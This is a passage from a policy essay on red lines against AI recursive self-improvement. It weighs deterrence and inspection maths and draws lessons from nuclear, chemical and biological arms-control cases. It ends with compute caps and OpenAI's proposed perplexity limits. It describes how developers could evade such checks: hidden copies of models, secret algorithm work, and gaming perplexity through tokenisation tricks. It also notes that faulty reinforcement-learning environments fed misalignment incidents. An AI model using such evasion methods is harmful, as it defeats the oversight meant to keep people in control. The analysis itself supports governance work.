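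A blurred line could deter a state earlier than a clear one. Suppose a state thinks its rival will attack once AI leads a certain share of the state's research, and considers every share between 60% and 100% equally likely to be the trigger. An attack would do the state 100 units of harm, and each extra ten percentage points of automation would bring it 15 units of benefit. Moving from 60% to 70% carries a one-in-four risk of attack, an expected loss of 25 units, so the state should stay at 60%. If the rival had announced a line at 80%, the state could have gone to just under 80%.

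But if the state thinks there is an even chance the rival is bluffing, the expected loss from that first step falls to 12.5, and the step becomes worthwhile. Ambiguity about the line therefore works best when nobody doubts the threat, but threats to sabotage AI projects are easy to doubt.

Ambiguity also works better when the forbidden act is far from everyday activity. Governments can keep well away from the point at which an attack on a power grid would start a nuclear war, because they have no routine need to attack power grids. AI companies, however, automate a little more of their research every month. To keep well clear of an undefined line, they would have to give up useful work without knowing how much was enough.

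Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague and suggest that regular talks could clarify it. If talks failed, a rival could still learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far, but only if it recognised the sabotage as a warning. Sabotage secret enough to avoid a crisis might look like a technical fault, and a company that simply repaired the fault would learn nothing about the line.

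### When most alarms are false

Suppose intelligence services watch 1,000 AI projects, and 50 of them (5%) cross the line. The services detect 80% of these, which gives 40 correct alarms. They also raise the alarm about 10% of the other 950, which adds 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

A state that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent project seven times out of ten. If sabotage requires 75% certainty, as in the example of the innocent laboratory, an alarm alone is not enough. The rival can do the same calculation and will doubt the threat. For 75% of alarms to be real, the services would have to cut their false-alarm rate from 10% to 1.4%. Successful deterrence would make alarms even less reliable. If it reduced the share of projects that crossed the line to 1%, only about 7% of alarms would be real.

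False alarms also reduce the reward for restraint. If every alarm led to an attack, a project that crossed the line would face an 80% risk of being attacked, and an innocent one 10%. Over ten such periods, an innocent project would have a 65% chance of at least one alarm. Its government would then have good reason to hide the project, which would make the next alarm harder to check.

States could reduce these errors by deciding together. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) compares voting rules for a coalition by how often each would lead to correct and mistaken retaliation. The table applies this comparison to three states with the error rates above, assuming their errors are independent.

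| Alarms needed for a response | Crossings that draw a response | Innocent projects that draw one | Share of responses that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state deciding alone | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 27% | 16% |
| Two of three | 90% | 2.8% | 63% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 96% |

Requiring two alarms deters best because it creates the widest gap between the risk of crossing the line and the risk of holding back, but more than a third of the responses would be mistaken. Requiring all three makes an attack much easier to justify but misses half the crossings. Real intelligence services would do worse than the table shows, since three services studying the same satellite images would tend to make the same errors.

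### Making restraint safe

A state ahead in AI has to convince its rivals that they will be safe if they don't attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game. The leader signals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage, and the weaker state then chooses whether to start a preventive conflict. But the leader gains its advantage only after the weaker state has chosen, when there may be nobody left who can make it keep its promise. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without the same rule. That would be a strong promise if China could verify it, but Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

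Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also protect their infrastructure so that neither expected to gain from a first strike. Mueller has moved in a similar direction since the RAND commentary. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient without disrupting technological progress.

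Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment brings complete dominance. If returns to research stay below 1, that is reasonable to expect. If they rise well above 1, a small lead could grow quickly, and a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it was most needed.

### Two players and a button

The need for threats also depends on whether states would want to start RSI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) analyses this as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player that starts RSI gains 1, and the other gains nothing from it. Each RSI process also does expected damage d to each player. If the damage from two processes adds up, one player's payoffs are as follows.

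| | The other player starts | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This player starts | 1 − 2d | 1 − d |
| This player holds back | −d | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − d, whatever the other does. When d is 1/4, both players start and each ends up with 1/2. When d is 3/4, starting is still each player's best choice, but each ends up with −1/2, which is worse than if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises when d is between 1/2 and 1. When d is 3/2, neither starts, because starting would lower a player's own payoff.

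However, the damage may not add up. Perhaps RSI is either always disastrous or always harmless and nobody knows which, so a second process adds no danger. If both players start, each then gets 1 − d. With d at 3/2, the game is a stag hunt with two stable outcomes. Either both players hold back and get 0, or both start and get −1/2. A player who holds back alone gets the worst result, −3/2.

Conitzer compares the players to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but a tenant whose neighbour lights candles anyway may as well enjoy some too. The tenants might also have always burned tiny candles and, out of habit, keep lighting candles when the shops sell only large ones.

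The two games require different kinds of red line. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by cheating on a partner who holds back, so an agreement needs a penalty. With d at 3/4, the gain is 1/4, and the expected penalty must be larger than that. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by starting alone, so each player mainly needs to know that the other is holding back. With d at 3/2, a player should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Inspections could provide that confidence without a threat of attack.

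Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about damage. With d at 3/2, the game remains a stag hunt as long as a second process adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first. Others also see the race as mainly a problem of trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, with arguing that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy because racing makes war and loss of control more likely.

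*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its nuclear model, states are more reluctant to strike first when war would be more destructive. In its AI model, waiting doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, so even the prospect of a terrible one doesn't make a state wait. This is the position of a state whose rival has already started. It is a good reason to agree before either side starts, but it doesn't prove that they can't agree.

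Conitzer's model leaves out much of what deterrence requires. Both players face the same benefits and damage, they choose only once, and neither can spy on or punish the other. The model also assumes that an attempt at RSI succeeds, although a real one might fail. Conitzer notes that people could make the choice more clear-cut by clearly defining a red line. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the damage, d. A government that believed d was 1/4 would want to start RSI, while one that believed d was 3/2 would not want to start it even without a rival.

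### A line that triggers an inspection

A 30% chance that an alarm is real is far too low to justify an attack but well above the 5% that might justify an inspection. In the example with 1,000 projects, inspectors would make 135 visits. Even if the visits had the same error rates as the first alarms, and the errors were independent, 77% of the projects that failed both checks would really have crossed the line. But only 64% of the projects that crossed the line would fail both checks.

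A blurred line also does less harm when states respond first by talking. A government unsure whether its companies' level of automation is acceptable can ask, and a mistake would cause it some delay and embarrassment. Hendrycks and Khoja also want talks and inspections, and the more cooperative versions of MAIM would try them before resorting to sabotage. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether states will accept inspections without a threat of attack.

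An inspection deters only if a bad result has consequences, such as a halt to new training runs or the loss of chip supplies. Governments must also decide what to do when a rival refuses to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's hostile intentions as confirmed if it protected its project and rejected talks and transparency despite earlier warnings. But an honest laboratory also has secrets to protect. If 80% of the guilty projects under suspicion and 20% of the innocent ones refused inspection, 63% of the refusals would come from guilty projects. That would justify economic pressure and closer surveillance, but not an attack, which requires 75%.

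Inspections also use up warning time. If RSI takes months to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks expects, a team already in place could finish a short inspection before it was too late. If it takes days or weeks, governments that want an inspection before they attack will have to request it while people still lead most of the research.

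## How have earlier red lines with disputed edges fared?

Long before AI, governments argued about where red lines lay and whether anyone had crossed them. Five red lines on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons show how such arguments tend to go.

### Weighing nuclear material

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, but the negotiators did not define "manufacture". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, therefore measures the amount of material, which is easier. Its unit, the significant quantity, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* from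 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the material is ready for use in a bomb, three months if it is in spent reactor fuel, and a year if it is uranium that needs more enrichment. These deadlines should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. But the one-month deadline is too long for the most urgent case, plutonium already in metal form, which the agency estimates would take only seven to ten days to convert.

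Even weighing plutonium leaves room for doubt. If a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing without showing up in the accounts, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's director general, who takes it to a Board of Governors from 35 states. The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. States accept this process for judging breaches, but it is slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium accounts in 1992, and the Board referred the case the next year, but North Korea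 still tested a bomb in 2006.

The agency also monitors only part of what a state needs for a usable nuclear arsenal. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) lists five requirements: bomb material, a warhead, a means of delivery, a military organisation and a strategy. The IAEA's authority covers only the first, which is hard to make and fairly easy to count. A state can therefore obey the treaty and still come within three to six months of a bomb, which is how Levite and Dalton define a "threshold" state. The negotiators knew this, because many governments would give up the bomb only if they could keep the option of building one in an emergency. A treaty on RSI might need a similar bargain, since each state would want to be ready to automate its research if a rival did.

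### Israel's line on Iran

In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said the world should stop Iran before it "completes the second stage of nuclear enrichment" (UN News, *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line' for action*). Experts took this to mean having enough 20% enriched uranium to make one bomb if it were enriched further. BICOM, a British research group that follows Israel, put that at about 225 kg. Iran had 90 kg and was adding 15 kg a month, so it would reach the line in nine months. IAEA inspectors already reported the size of the stock every quarter.

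Netanyahu said that "Faced with a clear red line, Iran will back down", according to the news site Naharnet. Iran did stay below the line for a while by converting much of its 20% uranium into oxide for reactor fuel. By May 2013 it had produced more than 300 kg but held only about 180 kg in a form ready for further enrichment. Whether it had crossed the line depended on whether the oxide counted, since Iran could convert it back with some work. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said that spring that Iran had crossed the line. Netanyahu replied that it had not, as The Forward reported in *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*. Although the line was set in kilograms, someone still had to decide whether Iran had crossed it, and the only person available to do so was Netanyahu, who had drawn it.

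Meanwhile, Iran went from a couple of hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to almost 20,000 in about a dozen years, according to Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016). Lebovic considers this at least as dangerous as a bigger stock of 20% uranium, because a country with more centrifuges can eventually fuel a larger arsenal. Netanyahu's line limited only the size of the stock, although inspectors could also count centrifuges.

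Iran accepted limits on both in agreements of 2013 and 2015. The United States left the second agreement in 2018. Iran then abandoned the limits step by step, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. At that level, 42 kg of uranium contains one significant quantity (25 ÷ 0.6), and by June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg. Iran had passed Netanyahu's line by 2022, but Israel did not openly bomb the enrichment plants until June 2025. In August 2024, Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* still urged American policymakers to work out how to "identify, declare, and enforce" a red line.

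The line may have restrained Iran for a year or two, though Iran was also under heavy sanctions and elected a more conciliatory president in 2013. Enforcing the line for longer would have been hard. Lebovic explains that Israel wanted an early line because its air force could not destroy deeply buried plants, whereas the United States had heavier bombs and could wait. The two allies therefore wanted different lines despite having much the same intelligence. Governments could disagree about RSI for the same reason, with those least able to stop a well-protected project wanting to act soonest.

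### "A whole bunch" of chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama said his red line in Syria's civil war was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his "calculus". *Red Lines for War* (2015) describes the statement as an attempt to show the world that his resolve was genuine. But Lebovic points out that Obama did not specify how much of a chemical would count, how certain the evidence had to be, how closely the Syrian government had to be involved, or what the United States would do.

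Small attacks soon tested each of these gaps. In April 2013 the White House said that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, but it wanted more proof before acting. By June it was confident, and estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, but it responded only by promising the rebels more support. On 21 August a chemical attack in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count. UN inspectors already in Damascus to investigate earlier attacks confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had used it.

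Obama prepared air strikes and then asked Congress to approve them. Before Congress voted, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 ships had removed the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

Air strikes would probably have destroyed much less of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile than the deal did, though many critics thought that Obama had ruined American credibility by not striking. A government that has just crossed a red line has reason to fear punishment, and while that fear lasts, its opponent can offer restraint in exchange for a concession. But the deal was incomplete, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people.

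### The smallest nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The United States and other nuclear powers understand this as a limit of zero yield, which forbids even a tiny explosion from a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some of them had wanted to allow small tests, but a limit of zero avoided the need to agree on a maximum size.

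More than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories help check compliance with the ban by detecting ground tremors, sound waves and traces of radioactive material. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, which had a yield of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT. But it cannot reliably detect an explosion equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT in an underground chamber. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield, and the State Department later raised similar concerns about China. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Inspectors cannot settle the matter on site, because the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and the United States, China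 and several other states must ratify it before that can happen.

Despite these disputes, the ban has worked well for larger explosions. Nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, but from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a weapon. States also learn less about new weapons from tests too small to detect than from large ones, so a state that cheats in secret gives up much of the benefit of testing.

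A nuclear test could also mark the point at which a state has the bomb. Lebovic reports that the political scientist Jacques Hymans favours this line because an explosion is unmistakable and nearly every state that builds a bomb will want to test it. Hymans and Gratias criticise Netanyahu's line for treating a significant quantity of uranium as practically equal to a bomb. Waiting for a test, however, could let a state hide enough material for several bombs first.

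A nuclear test is a clear event, but it can also be a poor guide to the danger because it may come at the wrong time or not at all. Levite and Dalton recount that American and Soviet officials discovered a South African test site in 1977 and pressed the government to stop. South Africa did not carry out the test, but it went on to build a handful of bombs in secret. India tested a device in 1974 but probably did not start building an arsenal until the 1980s or early 1990s.

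### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits work with dangerous germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" and bans types and quantities that such purposes cannot justify. A flask of anthrax that is legal in a vaccine laboratory may therefore be illegal in a weapons plant. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

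The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a major city, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. The violation, one of the largest in the history of arms control, went unproven for more than a decade after the leak. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

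Negotiators worked on a system of inspections from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected it, arguing that inspectors would put companies' trade secrets at risk and still fail to catch determined cheats.

### Why some lines held

| Line | Definition | Observable signs | Warning time | Accepted judge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Clear, by weight | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | Days to a year | Yes, but slow | Possible sanctions, not automatic |
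| Israel's line on Iran | Clear except for converted uranium | Good | Months | None | Implied attack |
| US line on Syria | Vague | Good for large attacks only | None, because the crossing was itself the harm | None | Unstated |
| Nuclear test ban | Clear in words | Good except for very small tests | Often too little to prevent a first bomb | None until the treaty is in force | Not fixed |
| Biological weapons ban | Depends on purpose | Poor | Little | Only the Security Council | Not fixed |

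None of these lines met all five conditions. The test ban held better than most, although it had no working judge and no fixed response to violations. Several governments could detect a large explosion with their own instruments, which made a judge less necessary. The established nuclear powers also had little need for more tests, because they had data from hundreds of earlier ones and could use computer simulations instead. A state that broke the ban would also have given its rivals an excuse to test.

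The biological weapons ban lacked these advantages. Cheating was hard to detect, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth having. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, in which an agreement lasts if cheating is easy to detect and not very tempting. Five cases cannot prove the rule, but they show that a precise definition isn't enough. Netanyahu's line was far more precise than Obama's, and Iran still crossed it once the agreements broke down.

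### How rivals test a line

A state can try to gain ground without starting a war through a fait accompli, a limited gain taken without permission in the hope that the victim will give way. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman gives the example of a criminal who, instead of shooting a wallet's owner or threatening to shoot, grabs the wallet and bets that the owner won't attack him to get it back. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only one, in the Falklands, provoked a war.

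Such grabs usually happen where a line is weak. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) reports that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 were in a grey area, such as an island between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. Altman identifies four weaknesses that invite them: a line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. Netanyahu's line was incomplete because it left out centrifuges, and Obama's was imprecise. The zero-yield limit is impossible to verify for the smallest tests. A red line at twice the earlier pace of AI progress could have all four weaknesses, since nothing special happens at double the pace, the measurements are rough, a company could automate its research without progressing faster, and rivals cannot see the evidence.

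According to *Salami Tactics*, a series of small gains, or salami tactics, is most attractive when retaliation would hurt the defender, the gains are easy to take and hard to reverse, further gains remain, and the challenger can calm fears about what it will do next. AI research fits this description closely, especially because a company cannot unlearn a discovery and can present each step towards automation as ordinary product development.

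The comparison with land has limits. Few states since 1918 have repeatedly seized pieces of the same neighbour's territory, perhaps because each seizure requires a new and visible decision to send troops. AI companies automate more of their research whenever they install a better model, usually for commercial reasons. The faits accomplis Altman describes also work only when the aims are limited. A rival might tolerate one more automated task but would have much more reason to fight over a project it expected to produce superintelligence.

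Altman thinks the best defence is often a tripwire, a small force that cannot stop an attack but makes it impossible to attack quietly. Western troops in Cold War West Berlin could not have held the city, but Soviet forces would have had to fight American, British and French soldiers to take it. Resident inspectors at an AI company could not stop it from automating its research, but the company would have to deceive or expel them to do so. An expulsion is much easier to recognise than a doubling of the pace of progress. Altman warns that a tripwire can itself provoke a rival, so it would be better to put inspectors in place by agreement, before a crisis.

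### Is a clear line always better?

Netanyahu argued that red lines prevent war, and Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, thought they would help diplomacy with Iran. Syria partly supports this view, because Obama's vague wording left room for small attacks. But Lebovic warns that a rival may "snuggle up" to a precise line, as Iran did when it converted its uranium. Guzansky, who studied American and Israeli red lines for Iran and Syria, adds that a rigid line lets the opponent decide when the side that drew it must act. Guzansky thinks vaguer lines can also deter if they are not bluffs.

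A line can also seem to permit whatever it leaves out. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) made this criticism when American officials singled out uranium enriched above 90% as the decisive sign of an Iranian bomb. Iran might have concluded that it could design warheads without provoking a response. Similarly, governments that banned only fully automated AI research might seem to approve everything short of it.

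A government can make its demand clear without specifying the punishment. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that if the Soviet Union placed offensive missiles in Cuba, "the gravest issues would arise". The Soviet Union was already preparing to send missiles, so the warning did not prevent the crisis. But Kennedy had not promised to attack, so he could respond with a naval blockade and negotiations that got the missiles removed. For RSI, governments could commit to an immediate inspection and leave harsher measures undecided.

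But clarity cannot settle disagreements about motives. Lebovic argues that disputes over nuclear numbers are often about what the other side intends. Levite and Dalton note that Japan could probably build a nuclear weapon within months. It causes far less alarm than Iran because few governments think it plans to build one. Likewise, Washington might consider a speed-up harmless in an American laboratory but alarming in a Chinese one.

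Inspections can change such judgements. Lebovic writes that American fears of a Soviet attack faded after the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in 1987 and later agreed to cut its land-based missiles, even though the structure of its nuclear forces had changed little. A government that opens its laboratories might therefore reassure its rivals even if the inspectors' measurements are imprecise.

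### Uranium and software

The nuclear comparison fails most obviously because inspectors can't weigh research as they can uranium. A country needs mines, factories and months of work to produce another 25 kg of bomb material, but it can copy a trained model in hours. Enrichment also leaves tiny particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall years later, but a laboratory that deletes its records may leave no trace of whether a person or an AI designed an experiment.

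Crossing an RSI line would be harder to undo than crossing a nuclear or chemical one, because a model can be easily copied. Iran could ship its uranium abroad, and Syria could hand over tonnes of chemicals for destruction. A company that had crossed an RSI line could delete its best model in front of inspectors and still keep a copy on a portable drive.

The significant quantity is also roughly tied to the harm, because a bomb needs a certain amount of nuclear material. No comparable amount of automation is known to start an intelligence explosion. On the related problem of predicting accidents, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but cannot yet do so for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments.

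The biological weapons ban is a closer comparison because researchers use the same equipment for permitted and forbidden work, a small change of purpose can make permitted work forbidden, and companies have secrets that inspectors might expose. The Soviet programme shows that a state can hide a great deal of research for years. Its employees revealed more about it than outside observation did, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers in AI companies.

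RSI also resembles the nuclear threshold, because a state or company can prepare each part separately and openly. In 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared his country's nuclear capabilities to car parts. Levite and Dalton quote him as saying that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, but "each one serves its own purpose". An AI company could say the same about systems that propose experiments, write the code and judge the results. A threshold state would still need three to six months to turn its parts into a bomb, while a company that had tested all its systems might need only a day to connect them.

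## Which easier-to-check limits could stand in for it?

Fisheries agencies cannot count the cod in the sea, so some limit the number of days boats may fish. Days are easy to count, and fewer fishing days usually leave more cod alive. But an owner limited to 100 days a year can buy a bigger engine and better sonar and catch more each day. The rule also keeps boats in harbour that would have caught very little.

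A proxy line on AI involves the same trade-off. It limits something easy to check, such as the computing power that goes into a model, instead of the danger itself. Inspectors then don't have to find out whether a person or an AI thought of each experiment. But the line will stop some harmless work and let some dangerous work through, as the forecaster in Field and colleagues' interviews warned about concrete red lines in general.

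### A cap on training compute

The most detailed proposal for a compute cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is low, at about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

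The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half its maximum, 16 of them would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10^22. The chip limit so makes the ban hard to break with legal equipment, but a small group could easily carry out medium-sized runs without the required approval.

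An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body to coordinate the checks. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt the violator's project. The draft specifies who would judge violations and how members would respond, which most proposals for an RSI line do not. But a council of two rivals could easily deadlock over an accusation against one of them.

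### Why a fixed cap wears out

Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, so a fixed cap on computing power would allow more capable AI over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs in a little over four years. At tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues mention, it would take two years. Governments could lower the cap every year to compensate, but inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers.

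Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. A jump like that could make the cap obsolete before anyone negotiated a new one.

For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. It would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect violations, which the paper considers practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. The research ban addresses the objection about algorithms, but it brings back the problem the cap was meant to avoid, because somebody must decide which ideas advance general AI and which only improve, for example, a self-driving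 car.

Automated AI research makes the ban even harder to enforce, because governments can interview a few thousand scientists but not every copy of a model. If running 10,000 automated researchers takes 600 to 23,000 chips, as estimated earlier, a legal group of 16 chips could run between 7 and about 270 of them. They would have little computing power left for experiments, but they could work on theory and small tests. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a model that can automate much of AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them. They wanted the cap in place before that happened. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's model research, so there may be little time left to do that. The version of their draft presented at a 2026 conference keeps the same two thresholds.

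A higher cap would restrict companies less, but it might not reduce the danger at all. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's internal data, reports a disclosure by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less compute than that, often far less. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would therefore have done little to prevent the speed-up that METR measured.

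A determined cheat would train at a hidden site or improve its algorithms in secret, and would use existing models to do the research. An honest developer would lose nearly all its work on new general-purpose models, possibly for decades. According to the draft, the United States would also give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Altman and Brockman, who lead OpenAI today, and Sutskever objected in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. MIRI answers that governments could limit the surveillance, and that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom far more.

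### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that better algorithms cannot erode in the same way, because they apply to the trained model. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until people had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Such limits would give the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* one of the tools they asked for.

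Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Suppose the next three words of a document are "the cat slept", and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, the same as if each word had been picked from four equally likely options. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called "loss", which would be about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

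The measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It depends on how good the model is rather than on how many chips trained it, so a company that finds a better algorithm reaches the limit sooner. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it much better than compute alone.

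Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits would cap ability, and the pace of progress would depend on how often they were raised. Most of the work of drawing a red line remains, because OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

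### Seven times as fast?

OpenAI tested 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on some of its own code and released the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

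The sevenfold jump overstates how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, because the old rate of 0.022 understates their earlier progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, but OpenAI had made nearly all the gains after pretraining.

AI may not have caused the jump, either. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described the spring 2026 model as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, people did most of the research and the results arrived together. That would explain a sudden drop better than a lasting one, so the next few models should show which account is right. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz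 doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

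Kaplan's main evidence concerns reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect the measured loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
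| o3 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is also large. At Anthropic's August 2026 pace of about 1.5 points a month on this index, 15.5 points would equal about ten months of progress. The index is Anthropic's own and has faults, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Kaplan also warns that companies restricted in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Kaplan's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

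Perplexity is easy to manipulate, too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, one such word in the test makes its perplexity infinite. Any auditor would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones, such as changing how the model splits text into tokens. Auditors would need to examine the company's training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

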